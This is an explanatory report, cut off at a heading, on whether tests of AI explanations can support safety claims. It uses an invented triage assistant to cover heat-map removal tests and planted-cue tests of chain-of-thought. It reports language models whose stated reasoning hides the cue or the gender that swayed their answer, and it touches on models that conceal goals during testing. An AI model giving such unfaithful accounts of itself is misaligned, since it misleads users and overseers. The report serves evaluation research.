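# Human tests of AI model explanations as evidence for safety claims

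## The explanations, the tests and the safety claims

An explanation of an AI model describes why the model gave a particular output, or how it produces outputs in general. Most current models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can tell from reading those numbers why a model answered as it did, so researchers have developed methods that produce explanations after the fact. Language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, will also generate explanations of their own outputs if a user asks. Developers and auditors sometimes offer such explanations as evidence that a model is safe.

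Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. They found that researchers in both fields use explanation methods to justify how systems reach decisions, often with the aim of guaranteeing safe decisions or fair treatment. In industry, these explanations would naturally go in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

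Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave the usual reason for wanting explanations instead of relying on tests of the system alone. For a complex task, nobody can list every scenario in which the system might fail, so testing is never complete. If the system can explain its reasoning, people can at least check whether the reasoning is sound. But this only works if the explanation is correct, and a wrong explanation may look exactly like a correct one, so the explanation needs to be tested too.

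### The triage case

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company offers a medical assistant, a language model that reads a user's message and answers yes or no to whether the person needs urgent care, with a short explanation. Users often add their own opinion of what is wrong ("I'm sure it's just a pulled muscle"). The explanations mention only symptoms, never these opinions. The company claims that the user's stated opinion doesn't influence the answer, and it uses the explanations as evidence.

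The claim matters because people play down heart attacks, and these people most need an assistant that ignores their guess. The assistant is the target model, the model whose behaviour the explanations are supposed to explain.

### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a user writes, "My chest has hurt for an hour and my left arm is numb, but I think I pulled a muscle," and the assistant answers yes.

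A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Here it might give 0.6 to the chest pain, 0.3 to the numb arm and 0.02 to the remark about the muscle. Software usually displays the scores as a heat-map, with the high-scoring words in darker colours. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a heat-map is a claim about which words mattered, which testers can check like any other claim.

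An explanation by example gives another case, such as an earlier message with similar symptoms that also got a yes, or a slightly altered message that would have got a no ("had the pain lasted ten seconds, the answer would have been no").

A self-explanation, the kind most users see, is the language model's own account in words of why it gave an answer, such as "I recommend urgent care because chest pain with numbness in the arm can be a sign of a heart attack." The model has learned to write text that reads well, so the fluency of an explanation is no reason to think it records the cause of the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point about an older design, in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. The component learns to produce explanations that sound right, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model did.

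The remaining kind of explanation describes activity inside the model. A researcher might report that one neuron (a single unit in the network) becomes active when a message mentions chest pain, and that this makes a yes answer more likely. These descriptions come from researchers with access to the model's internals, and ordinary users never see them.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

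An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate the two, and they give an example of the harm. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since an unconvincing one would have made the judge more cautious.

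They therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against a human-made answer key, because the key records what the model *should* have relied on, and an explanation should work equally well when the model is wrong. The triage case shows why this matters for safety. If the assistant wrote, "I answered no because you said it was a pulled muscle," any doctor would mark the explanation down as terrible medicine, but an auditor would want to see it more than any other.

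Finding that people do better work with explanations also doesn't show that the explanations are true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose heat-maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking heat-maps and get better at spotting errors, even though every heat-map is false by design.

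A third property, simulatability, is how well a predictor can say what the target model will output on inputs whose outputs the predictor has not seen. The predictor may be a person or a language model standing in for one. Unlike plausibility, simulatability can be checked against a right answer, because testers can run the target model. The usual measure is the simulatability gain, which is the accuracy of predictions made with the explanation minus the accuracy without it.

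Jacovi and Goldberg trace the link between simulatability and faithfulness to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They find this assumption beneath much of the literature but do not endorse it. If it holds, an explanation that leads people to the wrong predictions must be unfaithful. But correct predictions don't establish that an explanation is faithful, because two models can agree on every input anyone has tried while working quite differently inside.

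People can predict an assistant's answers with high accuracy from an explanation that is completely false. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the assistant follows the user's opinion and ignores symptoms entirely, but its explanations cite the symptoms. Most people with alarming symptoms are alarmed, so the opinion and the symptoms lead to the same answer in 90 of 100 ordinary messages. A predictor who believes the explanations gets those 90 right and the other ten wrong. Those ten messages come from people who wrongly think they are fine and people who are worried but well, and a random sample of messages will contain few of them.

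Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation leaves something out, so a critic can always find some input on which it misleads, and a flat verdict of "unfaithful" is easy to reach and means little. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That seems the right question for a safety claim, provided the region includes the inputs where a failure would hurt someone.

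### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of evaluating explanations by how close they come to real use. Their scheme remains the common vocabulary.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For the triage assistant, nurses on a telephone line would see its answers with or without explanations, and researchers would count how many wrong answers the nurses caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language systems, notes that researchers in that field rarely do such studies because they take a lot of time and have to start over for each application.

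*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument measures plausibility. They might instead do forward simulation, predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation, or counterfactual simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe counterfactual simulation as asking what would have to change in the input for the output to change. This report uses the term for a close variant, in which the predictor sees the original input, its output and, in one condition, the explanation, and then predicts the output on an altered input.

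*Functionally-grounded* evaluation scores explanations without human participants, using a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once human studies have shown that the proxy tracks something people need. Perturbation tests, which also need no human judges, change the input in the way the explanation suggests and check whether the output changes accordingly.

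This order roughly ranks the tests by the strength of their evidence that explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful. As the punctuation example shows, a study with nurses could provide evidence that the assistant's explanations help them catch errors, but not determine whether the user's opinion sways the answer. A perturbation test, which swaps the opinion and reruns the model, gives much more direct evidence about the company's claim.

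### Three ways a result can mislead

Social scientists long ago named the ways a sound-looking study can fail to support its conclusion, in a framework that goes back to the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts that framework to experiments with AI.

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is said to measure. A study lacks construct validity if it reports people's "understanding of the model" but measures how much they like the explanations. Another common problem is that a test covers only the easy part of the property, a failure of what *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls content validity. The paper also says that construct validity has received little attention in AI evaluation.

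A study has internal validity if the difference between two conditions came from the thing the researchers varied. If the group with explanations also spent twice as long on each case, the extra time might account for its better predictions. Researchers use controls to deal with such problems, and studies of AI have some unusual ones, such as a developer updating the model halfway through the study.

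External validity is whether a result holds for models, people and inputs other than those tested. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of worrying properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and gave none a high mark for external validity. They add that a high mark may be impossible for the most dangerous properties, because nobody can responsibly create realistic conditions for testing them.

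A dispute over real triage systems shows that these distinctions can matter. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. It chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%). Those 64 responses came from just four case descriptions covering two medical conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned asthma.

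Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six general-purpose models on one version of each of the 60 cases. On the four emergencies, the models chose too low a level in 17% of responses under the original exam-style format, 50% when the case came as a patient-style message and they answered freely, and 21% when they got the same message but had to pick a letter. All the free-text responses scored as errors advised seeing a doctor that same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, one model recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

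Fraile Navarro and colleagues' figures show that a percentage like ChatGPT Health's 51.6% measures the answer format along with the medical judgement. They do not show that the 51.6% was wrong, because the researchers did not test ChatGPT Health. The format's effect was not consistent in direction, so nobody can simply subtract it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states the general rule that someone who relies on a test must show it is valid for the particular claim and use at issue, and that good predictive performance alone does not establish this.

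### Four types of safety claim

The claim that "the model is safe" is too vague to test. Developers also make at least four types of more specific claim, and each type fails in a different way.

| Type of claim | In the triage case | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | "It misses fewer than 1% of urgent cases" | A representative sample with too many misses for 1% to be believable |
| Dependence | "The answer does not depend on the user's stated opinion" | Messages that differ only in the opinion, with answers that differ more often than reruns of one message do |
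| Absence | "It never tells someone with stroke symptoms to wait" | One confirmed instance |
| Internal state | "It is not aiming to deceive the user" | Evidence that it has such an aim, which outputs alone seldom settle |

A single failure does not disprove a claim about a failure rate. The number of failures and the kinds of cases tested both matter. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how three chatbots handled respiratory questions. Out of 150 answers each, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 7, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 and Grok 4.1 in 20. A true rate of 1% would produce one or two such answers in 150, so a claim of "under 1%" would be doubtful for all three. ChatGPT-5.5's rate was 4.7% overall but 8% among high-risk cases, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the cases tested.

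The company's claim in the triage case is about dependence, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a very similar claim. Some of their versions included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or a false alarm. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, these remarks raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. In clear cases, the researchers counted recommendations that were too low and found no significant effect. A developer who tested only textbook cases could therefore have reported in good faith that other people's opinions made no difference.

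The same study found no significant effect of the patient's race, but its figures were compatible with anything from about 8 percentage points fewer dangerous errors for Black patients to 14 points more. Failing to detect a dependence in a small sample does not show that there isn't one.

Absence claims are the most lopsided because one confirmed counterexample disproves them, but no finite number of clean tests can prove them when the possible scenarios are endless. Developers would often do better to claim a very low rate instead.

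Claims about a model's internal states are harder still to test. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it does not believe the model has "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risk of sabotage, and put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". Refuting the first claim would require distinguishing a model without such goals from one that has them but behaves well during tests, and the two can produce identical outputs. Bad behaviour does not settle the matter either. Uuk and colleagues judge strategic deception only "weakly plausible" on the published evidence, partly because the apparent deception might be pattern matching under artificial prompts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post about the safety document for a later Anthropic model, accepts that nothing in the document shows the model to be unsafe, but argues that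 some of its reassuring verdicts are more confident than its methods justify.

### From the explanation to the claim

Between the assistant's explanation and the company's safety claim lie several inferences, and it helps to write them out.

1. **Explanation.** The assistant answers yes and cites chest pain and a numb arm.
2. **Prediction.** If those symptoms decided the answer, then changing the user's opinion and leaving the symptoms alone should not change it.
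3. **Tested behaviour.** Testers send messages with the opinion changed, and the answers stay the same.
4. **Behaviour in use.** The answers would also stay the same across the messages that real users send.
5. **Claim.** The user's stated opinion has no influence on the answer.

The first step already goes beyond what the assistant wrote, because the explanation listed some symptoms without ruling out other factors. To get a prediction about opinions, one has to assume that any factor the explanation omits did not count, and most explanations are too short to justify that. An auditor should ask the company to commit to that assumption explicitly.

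Testing the prediction raises questions of construct and internal validity. If the testers replace "I think I pulled a muscle" with "I'm terrified, the pain is crushing", they change the symptoms along with the opinion, so they can't tell which change led to a different answer. Language models also often give different answers to the same message on different runs, so the testers need to know how often that happens before they attribute a changed answer to the opinion.

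External validity concerns whether test results hold in real use. Real users ramble, contradict themselves and repeat their opinions over several messages. An assistant that keeps its answer after one mild remark might change it when the user states the same opinion a third time.

The last step is short for a dependence claim because the claim is about behaviour. A claim that the assistant is not trying to please its users would also need an argument linking the assistant's behaviour to its aims.

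Testers could support steps 3 to 5 equally well by swapping opinions in several thousand messages without reading an explanation, and for a claim as simple as this one they should. An explanation is useful for messages that nobody has tested. If it correctly describes what drives the answers, it gives a reason to expect the same behaviour on those messages, and it may help testers find ones worth trying. The explanation therefore has to predict behaviour well in cases other than those that suggested it.

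### When an explanation counts as evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a standard for explanations of how models work. Benchmarks record what a model does, and two models with the same score may work in very different ways, one much more fragile than the other. An account of the mechanism could tell them apart, but the paper argues that it counts as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if it identifies the same mechanism across repeated runs and still holds on inputs unlike those that suggested it. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do under conditions that nobody has yet tried.

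Their main illustration is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine form of "doctor". The question is whether it chose that form because the person is a doctor. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male person is a doctor, a researcher who finds a neuron that drives the masculine form and is active for every doctor could equally well call it a "doctor neuron" or a "male neuron". The model is biased if the first description is right, but if the second is right, it may only be marking a gender that the sentence supplies. More sentences about male doctors can't settle which is right, because both descriptions fit them. A test has to include a female doctor or a man with another job.

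The triage assistant has the same problem with opinions and symptoms, which usually travel together.

Lee and colleagues then grade four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Attention maps, which show how strongly the model weights each input word, fail all three. Concept bottleneck models, which route decisions through concepts that experts have labelled, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into a large set of candidate concepts, fail on reproducibility. In one case the paper cites, a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat-style text did not carry over to ordinary web text. Probing, which trains a small classifier to detect a property from the model's internal activity, does best, with a pass on reproducibility and a "maybe" on the other two.

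These grades are judgements made in a position paper, and no experiment supports the table as a whole. Many ordinary benchmarks would fail the same standards, but that hardly helps a developer who cites an explanation because the benchmarks were not enough.

The standards apply equally well to self-explanations, heat-maps and neurons. As worded, the company's claim that "our explanations cite only symptoms" makes no specific prediction. A testable version might be that, for borderline messages from real users, reversing the stated opinion while leaving every symptom in place changes the answer no more often than resending the same message does.

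## Removing the inputs an explanation calls important

Dozens of methods can produce a heat-map, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.) They argue that every method relies on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be "absent". An auditor who receives one heat-map should therefore bear in mind that another respectable method might have highlighted different words.

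The most common check on a heat-map is a perturbation test in which testers remove the words it calls important.

### Four scores

Testers proceed as follows.

1. Run the model on the full input and record the probability it gives to its answer.
2. Rank the parts of the input (words or pixels) by their attribution scores.
3. Remove the highest-ranked part, run the model again and record the new probability.
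4. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of the input removed, and compute the area under the curve.

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's predicted probability as testers remove the highest-ranked parts of the input first. If the ranking is accurate, the probability should drop sharply early on, so a small area is good. In the insertion test, testers start from a blank input and add the highest-ranked parts first, so a large area is good. *RISE* (2018) introduced both tests under these names for image classifiers.

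For text, researchers more often use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven language datasets. Both measures compare the full input with a single cut, such as the top two words. In the table, x is the full input, n is the number of parts in x, p is the probability of the answer the model gave on x, and Σ adds up the values for k = 1 to n.

| Score | Formula | Better explanations score |
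|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (1/n) Σ p(x without its top k parts) | Low |
| Insertion | (1/n) Σ p(only the top k parts of x) | High |
| Comprehensiveness | p(x) − p(x without its top k parts) | High |
| Sufficiency | p(x) − p(only the top k parts of x) | Low |

All four need the model's probabilities. If a company gives auditors only the text of the answers, the auditors can estimate a probability by running each message many times and counting how often each answer appears.

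### A worked example

Suppose the assistant in the triage case gives "urgent" a probability of 0.90 for the message "My chest has hurt for an hour and my left arm is numb, but I think I pulled a muscle," and the heat-map ranks "chest" and "numb" highest. Without these two words the probability is 0.35, and with only these two it is 0.80. The heat-map therefore scores well on both measures, with a high comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and a low sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

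Now the testers remove two words at random, repeat this many times, and find an average probability of 0.60. Removing any two words thus costs 0.30, so 0.30 of the 0.55 drop needs no special importance, and only the other 0.25 counts in the heat-map's favour. (About one random pair in five will include "chest" or "numb", so a stricter control would draw from the other 18 words.)

Explanation methods sometimes fail to beat a random ranking. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores on 2,000 photographs. Occlusion, a standard method that covers one patch of the image at a time, scored below random in three of four comparisons. RISE, another explanation method, scored two to four times as high as random.

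Opposing influences can cancel out in a sufficiency score, which matters for the company's claim. A score of 0.10 means that the other 18 words together moved the probability by only 0.10. But "hurt" and "left arm" might have raised it by 0.25 while the remark about the muscle lowered it by 0.15. The user's opinion would then have influenced the probability, but the score would not show it.

Readers also need to check which convention a paper uses. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, define sufficiency as one minus the drop, so the example's 0.10 becomes 0.90 and a higher score is better. They also rescale the scores by the drop when the whole input is blank. If a blank message got 0.20, that drop would be 0.70, and a comprehensiveness of 0.55 would become 0.55/0.70, or 0.79.

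### Inputs unlike the training data

Without its top two words, the example reads "My has hurt for an hour and my left arm is, but I think I pulled a muscle." The model has probably seen very little text like this in training. The main problem with removal tests is that if the probability of "urgent" falls, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may just be behaving erratically on garbled text.

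Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect can be. Their image classifier got 76.68% of test photographs right, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A network trained from scratch on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, but the original network couldn't use it because the altered images were unlike anything in its training data.

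They also built a small artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Removing the useless features first still quickly reduced the model's performance, so a completely false explanation looked good on a deletion test.

Unfamiliar inputs can also give an accurate heat-map a bad score, because a model might stay confident after losing all of the evidence. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a similar case, in which a classifier of handwritten digits was 91% confident about an image of pure noise.

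Insertion is less reliable than deletion because it starts from a blank image, so *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion. The paper also notes that sharp heat-maps do better on deletion and spread-out ones do better on insertion. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) ran both tests on several datasets, including medical images, and got contradictory results. A developer who reports only one of the two scores may have chosen the more favourable one.

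The evidence for text is no more reassuring. Zhao and Aletras measured how often each score ranked a real attribution above a random one, across five methods and four datasets. Comprehensiveness did so in 39% of cases and sufficiency in 35%, where chance would give 50% if there were no ties. When they used a softer form of removal, which blanks out part of each word's internal representation in proportion to its importance, the figures rose to 53% and 46%. These results could mean that the scores are poor at recognising good attributions or that the attributions are little better than random, and a test without a known right answer can't distinguish between the two.

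### Retraining, and its price

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Testers compute a heat-map for every image in the training and test sets and replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network has trained on images with blanked-out pixels, a drop in accuracy is no longer explained by such images being unfamiliar.

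Three popular explanation methods (raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal on all three image datasets. Two methods that combine many noisy heat-maps, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did far better than random.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. The study required training five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, or 2,700 training runs in total. No outside auditor could do anything similar with a large language model.

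Retraining also changes what the test measures. The retrained network is a different model from the one the heat-maps describe, as Hooker and colleagues concede. As *GANMEX* (2020) notes, ROAR is more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose the triage assistant relies on the word "chest". If testers delete that word from every training message, a new assistant can learn to rely on "numb" and "breathless" and do just as well. ROAR would then score "chest" as unimportant, even though it determined the original assistant's answers. Hooker and colleagues reply that testing at many levels of removal should reveal such redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last substitute is removed. That seems right for their 16-feature example, but natural language has a great many substitutes.

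The score also depends on how smooth the heat-map is. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing alone made one method's ROAR results match those of two methods with smoother heat-maps, although smoothing adds no information about the model.

### Filling the gaps

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identified a subtler fault in ROAR. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. An accurate heat-map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. The retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the accurate heat-map gets a bad score.

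They express this with mutual information, written I(a; b), which is how much knowing a reveals about b. Let C be the correct class, M the shape of the removed region and x′ the damaged image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

ROAR in effect measures the left side. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what testers want to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the removed region, and the third is a correction that can cancel the second. If every removed pixel gets the same fixed colour, the shape is plainly visible in x′, so the correction is zero and the second term counts in full. That term was large in practice. A network that saw only the shapes of the removed regions classified almost 80% of images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

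Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes removed pixels harder to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour, 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. With the old fixed colour, eight explanation methods ranked by removing the most important pixels first had an unrelated ranking when the least important were removed first (correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also stopped making much difference, so testers could skip it, and the time to evaluate one method fell from 3,903 seconds to 33.

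ROAD is probably the better choice for images, but ROAR and ROAD can agree and both be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented again at a 2026 workshop) reports a persistent bias towards blurry heat-maps in both tests. ROAD's filling method also doesn't carry over to text, because it relies on neighbouring pixels resembling each other. Averaging "my" and "has" can't recover the word "chest" between them.

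For text, the natural fix is to replace the removed words with others that make a normal message, perhaps written by a language model. Qiu and colleagues object that, for images, generating replacements is slow and a picture that looks plausible to a person may still be unlike the training data. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacements chosen without regard to the rest of the input and replacements chosen to fit it. The first kind may produce nonsense. The second may put back the word that was removed, since "chest" may well be the best fit in a message that still mentions a numb left arm.

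*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) is a careful example of this kind of work, testing six systems that flag crimes and accidents in video. The researchers removed elements from a description of each scene and used what remained to regenerate the data each detector reads, rather than deleting parts of that data directly. Removing the outcomes, along with the people and actions that led to them, lowered all six detectors' scores on the standard performance measure by 4.2 to 6.8 points. Removing the same number of random elements lowered scores by at most 1.1 points, although it altered the data about as much.

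They then trained a second generator with the added objective of making the removal of important inputs stand out. With this generator, removing important inputs clearly beat removing random ones for only one of the six detectors. A tool trained to find a contrast tends to produce one, and this problem showed up only in the comparison with random removals. Even the better version depends on the scene descriptions, and different AI models described the links between events in the same video quite differently.

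### Tests with a known answer

In all of these studies, nobody knows what the model really relied on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *AttributionLab* by building networks by hand. Their main network takes an image with patches of several colours and outputs which colour covers the most pixels. They set every weight themselves, so they know exactly which pixels count.

Designing only the data would not have been enough. In one of their experiments, a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge of the image. It ignored those in the centre, which were half of what it was supposed to use.

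Researchers ranked attribution methods by how well each one recovered the truth, and again by removal tests. In one version of the network, they added a component that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings. Sensitivity-N checks whether the scores of a group of pixels add up to the change in the network's output when the group is removed.

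| Removal test | Predictable on unfamiliar inputs | Unpredictable on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

In the more realistic version, the insertion ranking was uninformative. The deletion ranking was informative but would often put two methods in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues tested only toy image networks, not transformers, the design behind current language models. Still, I see no reason to expect removal tests to do better on a harder problem.

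The same setup can test the attribution methods directly, and small choices mattered a lot. Integrated Gradients needs a reference colour that stands for "nothing here". It failed when that colour was pure black and passed when it was the true background, a nearly black grey. Another method, DeepSHAP, found the relevant pixels but often got wrong whether they counted for or against the answer. That error would be serious in the triage case, where who gets hurt depends on which way an opinion pushes the assistant.

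According to Zhang and colleagues, a method that fails their test on a simple network with a known answer can't be called faithful in general, but one that passes may still fail elsewhere.

### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a check that changes the network and leaves the input intact. Testers replace the network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the heat-map changes. In another version, they train a new network on data whose labels have been shuffled, so that there is nothing sensible to learn.

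If the heat-map looks the same after the scrambling, it can't have depended on what the model learned. It might only trace the outlines of objects, which would look convincing in any photograph. Failing this check seriously weakens the case of a developer who offers heat-maps as safety evidence.

A method may produce similar heat-maps for a trained network and a scrambled one and still be accurate. If a picture contains one bright object on an empty background, both networks may respond mainly to that object. The result also depends on how testers measure similarity, since two heat-maps with opposite signs look identical if the software discards the signs. Testers should therefore reject a method for this failure only if it recurs across several tasks and more than one similarity measure.

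Passing shows much less, because a method that produced fresh random noise each time would pass perfectly. Ra-NEM, which Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) present in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, is a less obvious example. It trains a small extra network to produce heat-maps from the main model's internal activity. They found a correlation of only 0.051 between the heat-maps before and after scrambling the main model, and they conclude that the method reflects how the model works and has not just learned to outline objects. But scrambling the model also scrambles the extra network's input, so the heat-maps would have changed even if the network had only learned to outline objects.

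### Explanations trained to score well

Ra-NEM is also the clearest example so far of optimising explanations for the test itself. Møller and colleagues reason that since researchers widely treat insertion and deletion as measures of faithfulness, one may as well maximise them directly. During training, the extra network ranks an image's pixels, and the software keeps a random number of the top ones and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. The extra network then adjusts so that the main model keeps its original answer.

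Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 on the combined score (insertion minus deletion) across four image models, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It ranked first on three of the models but fifth on the other, so even direct optimisation doesn't guarantee the highest score.

The scores varied considerably with the filling. On one model, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with black, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur. It beat both rivals in that comparison with every filling, which is somewhat reassuring, but Møller and colleagues had used all three fillings in training. They also report that changing the model's answer required removing fewer pixels with Ra-NEM than with its rivals, but this is another removal test and has the same weakness as the others.

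Ra-NEM's heat-maps may still be correct, but insertion and deletion are imperfect measures of faithfulness. Optimising for them favours any pixels that raise the score, including those whose removal merely confuses the model. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful if the developer trained for that score. An auditor should ask whether the explanation method was tuned on removal tests and, if so, run a test that the developer did not use.

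Nielsen and colleagues' own proposal has a related problem, even without tuning. To avoid removing pixels, they add a faint copy of the heat-map to the image and measure how far accuracy falls. Raw gradients did best, as the team had expected. But a gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change to the input has the greatest effect, so the test is close to circular.

### What a good score supports

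Suppose the triage company tests on real messages, replaces words in several ways, compares every result with random removal, and has not tuned its heat-maps on the tests. If the heat-maps score far above random, the company can claim that, on messages like these, the words marked as important affect this assistant's answers more than other words do. That gives testers a good idea of what to change next, but it doesn't show that the explanations would help anyone. Colin and colleagues found that such scores are poor predictors of how useful explanations are to people.

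A high score also doesn't support the claim that the user's opinion has no influence. A heat-map scores well by identifying the most important words, but the company's claim is about words the heat-map marks as unimportant. Suppose a borderline message gets 0.52 for "urgent" without the user's opinion and 0.46 with it. The opinion's effect is only 0.06, so a perfectly accurate heat-map would colour it faintly and score well. But if the assistant answers yes above 0.50, the opinion has changed the answer from yes to no. To test its claim, the company still has to swap the opinions in borderline messages, however well the heat-map scores.

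## Checking a language model's account of its own answer

A self-explanation doesn't score the input's words by importance, so testers can't delete them in that order. Instead, they can add something to the input that shouldn't affect the answer, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the addition.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They applied it to chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, which people often read as an explanation. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank describe two of the additions made to the prompts: a suggested answer, and a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. Such additions changed the models' answers,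 but the reasoning didn't mention them.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a similar example. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character in both versions and never mentioned gender.

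### The planted-cue test, step by step

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, planted cues in multiple-choice exam questions. Their procedure is typical.

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the questions on which the answer switched to the one the cue suggested.
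4. Have a judge, usually another language model, read the reasoning from the run with the cue and decide whether it attributes the answer to the cue.
5. Divide the number of switches that the reasoning attributes to the cue by the total number of switches.

One question asked which culture was once called the temple-mound builders. The model correctly answered "Mississippian", but switched to "Hohokam" when the prompt included a professor's opinion. The judge passed reasoning that mentioned respecting the professor's choice and failed reasoning that only asserted that the Hohokam were the mound builders. Repeating the sentence about the professor wasn't enough to pass, because the judge looked for a sign that the model would otherwise have answered differently.

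Some answers switch for reasons unrelated to the cue. Chua and Evans found that randomness and small changes in wording switched 1% to 5% of answers, so they used only cues that switched more, typically 10% to 30%. Testers who skip this control will count explanations as unfaithful for omitting a cue that had no effect.

### Results on reasoning models

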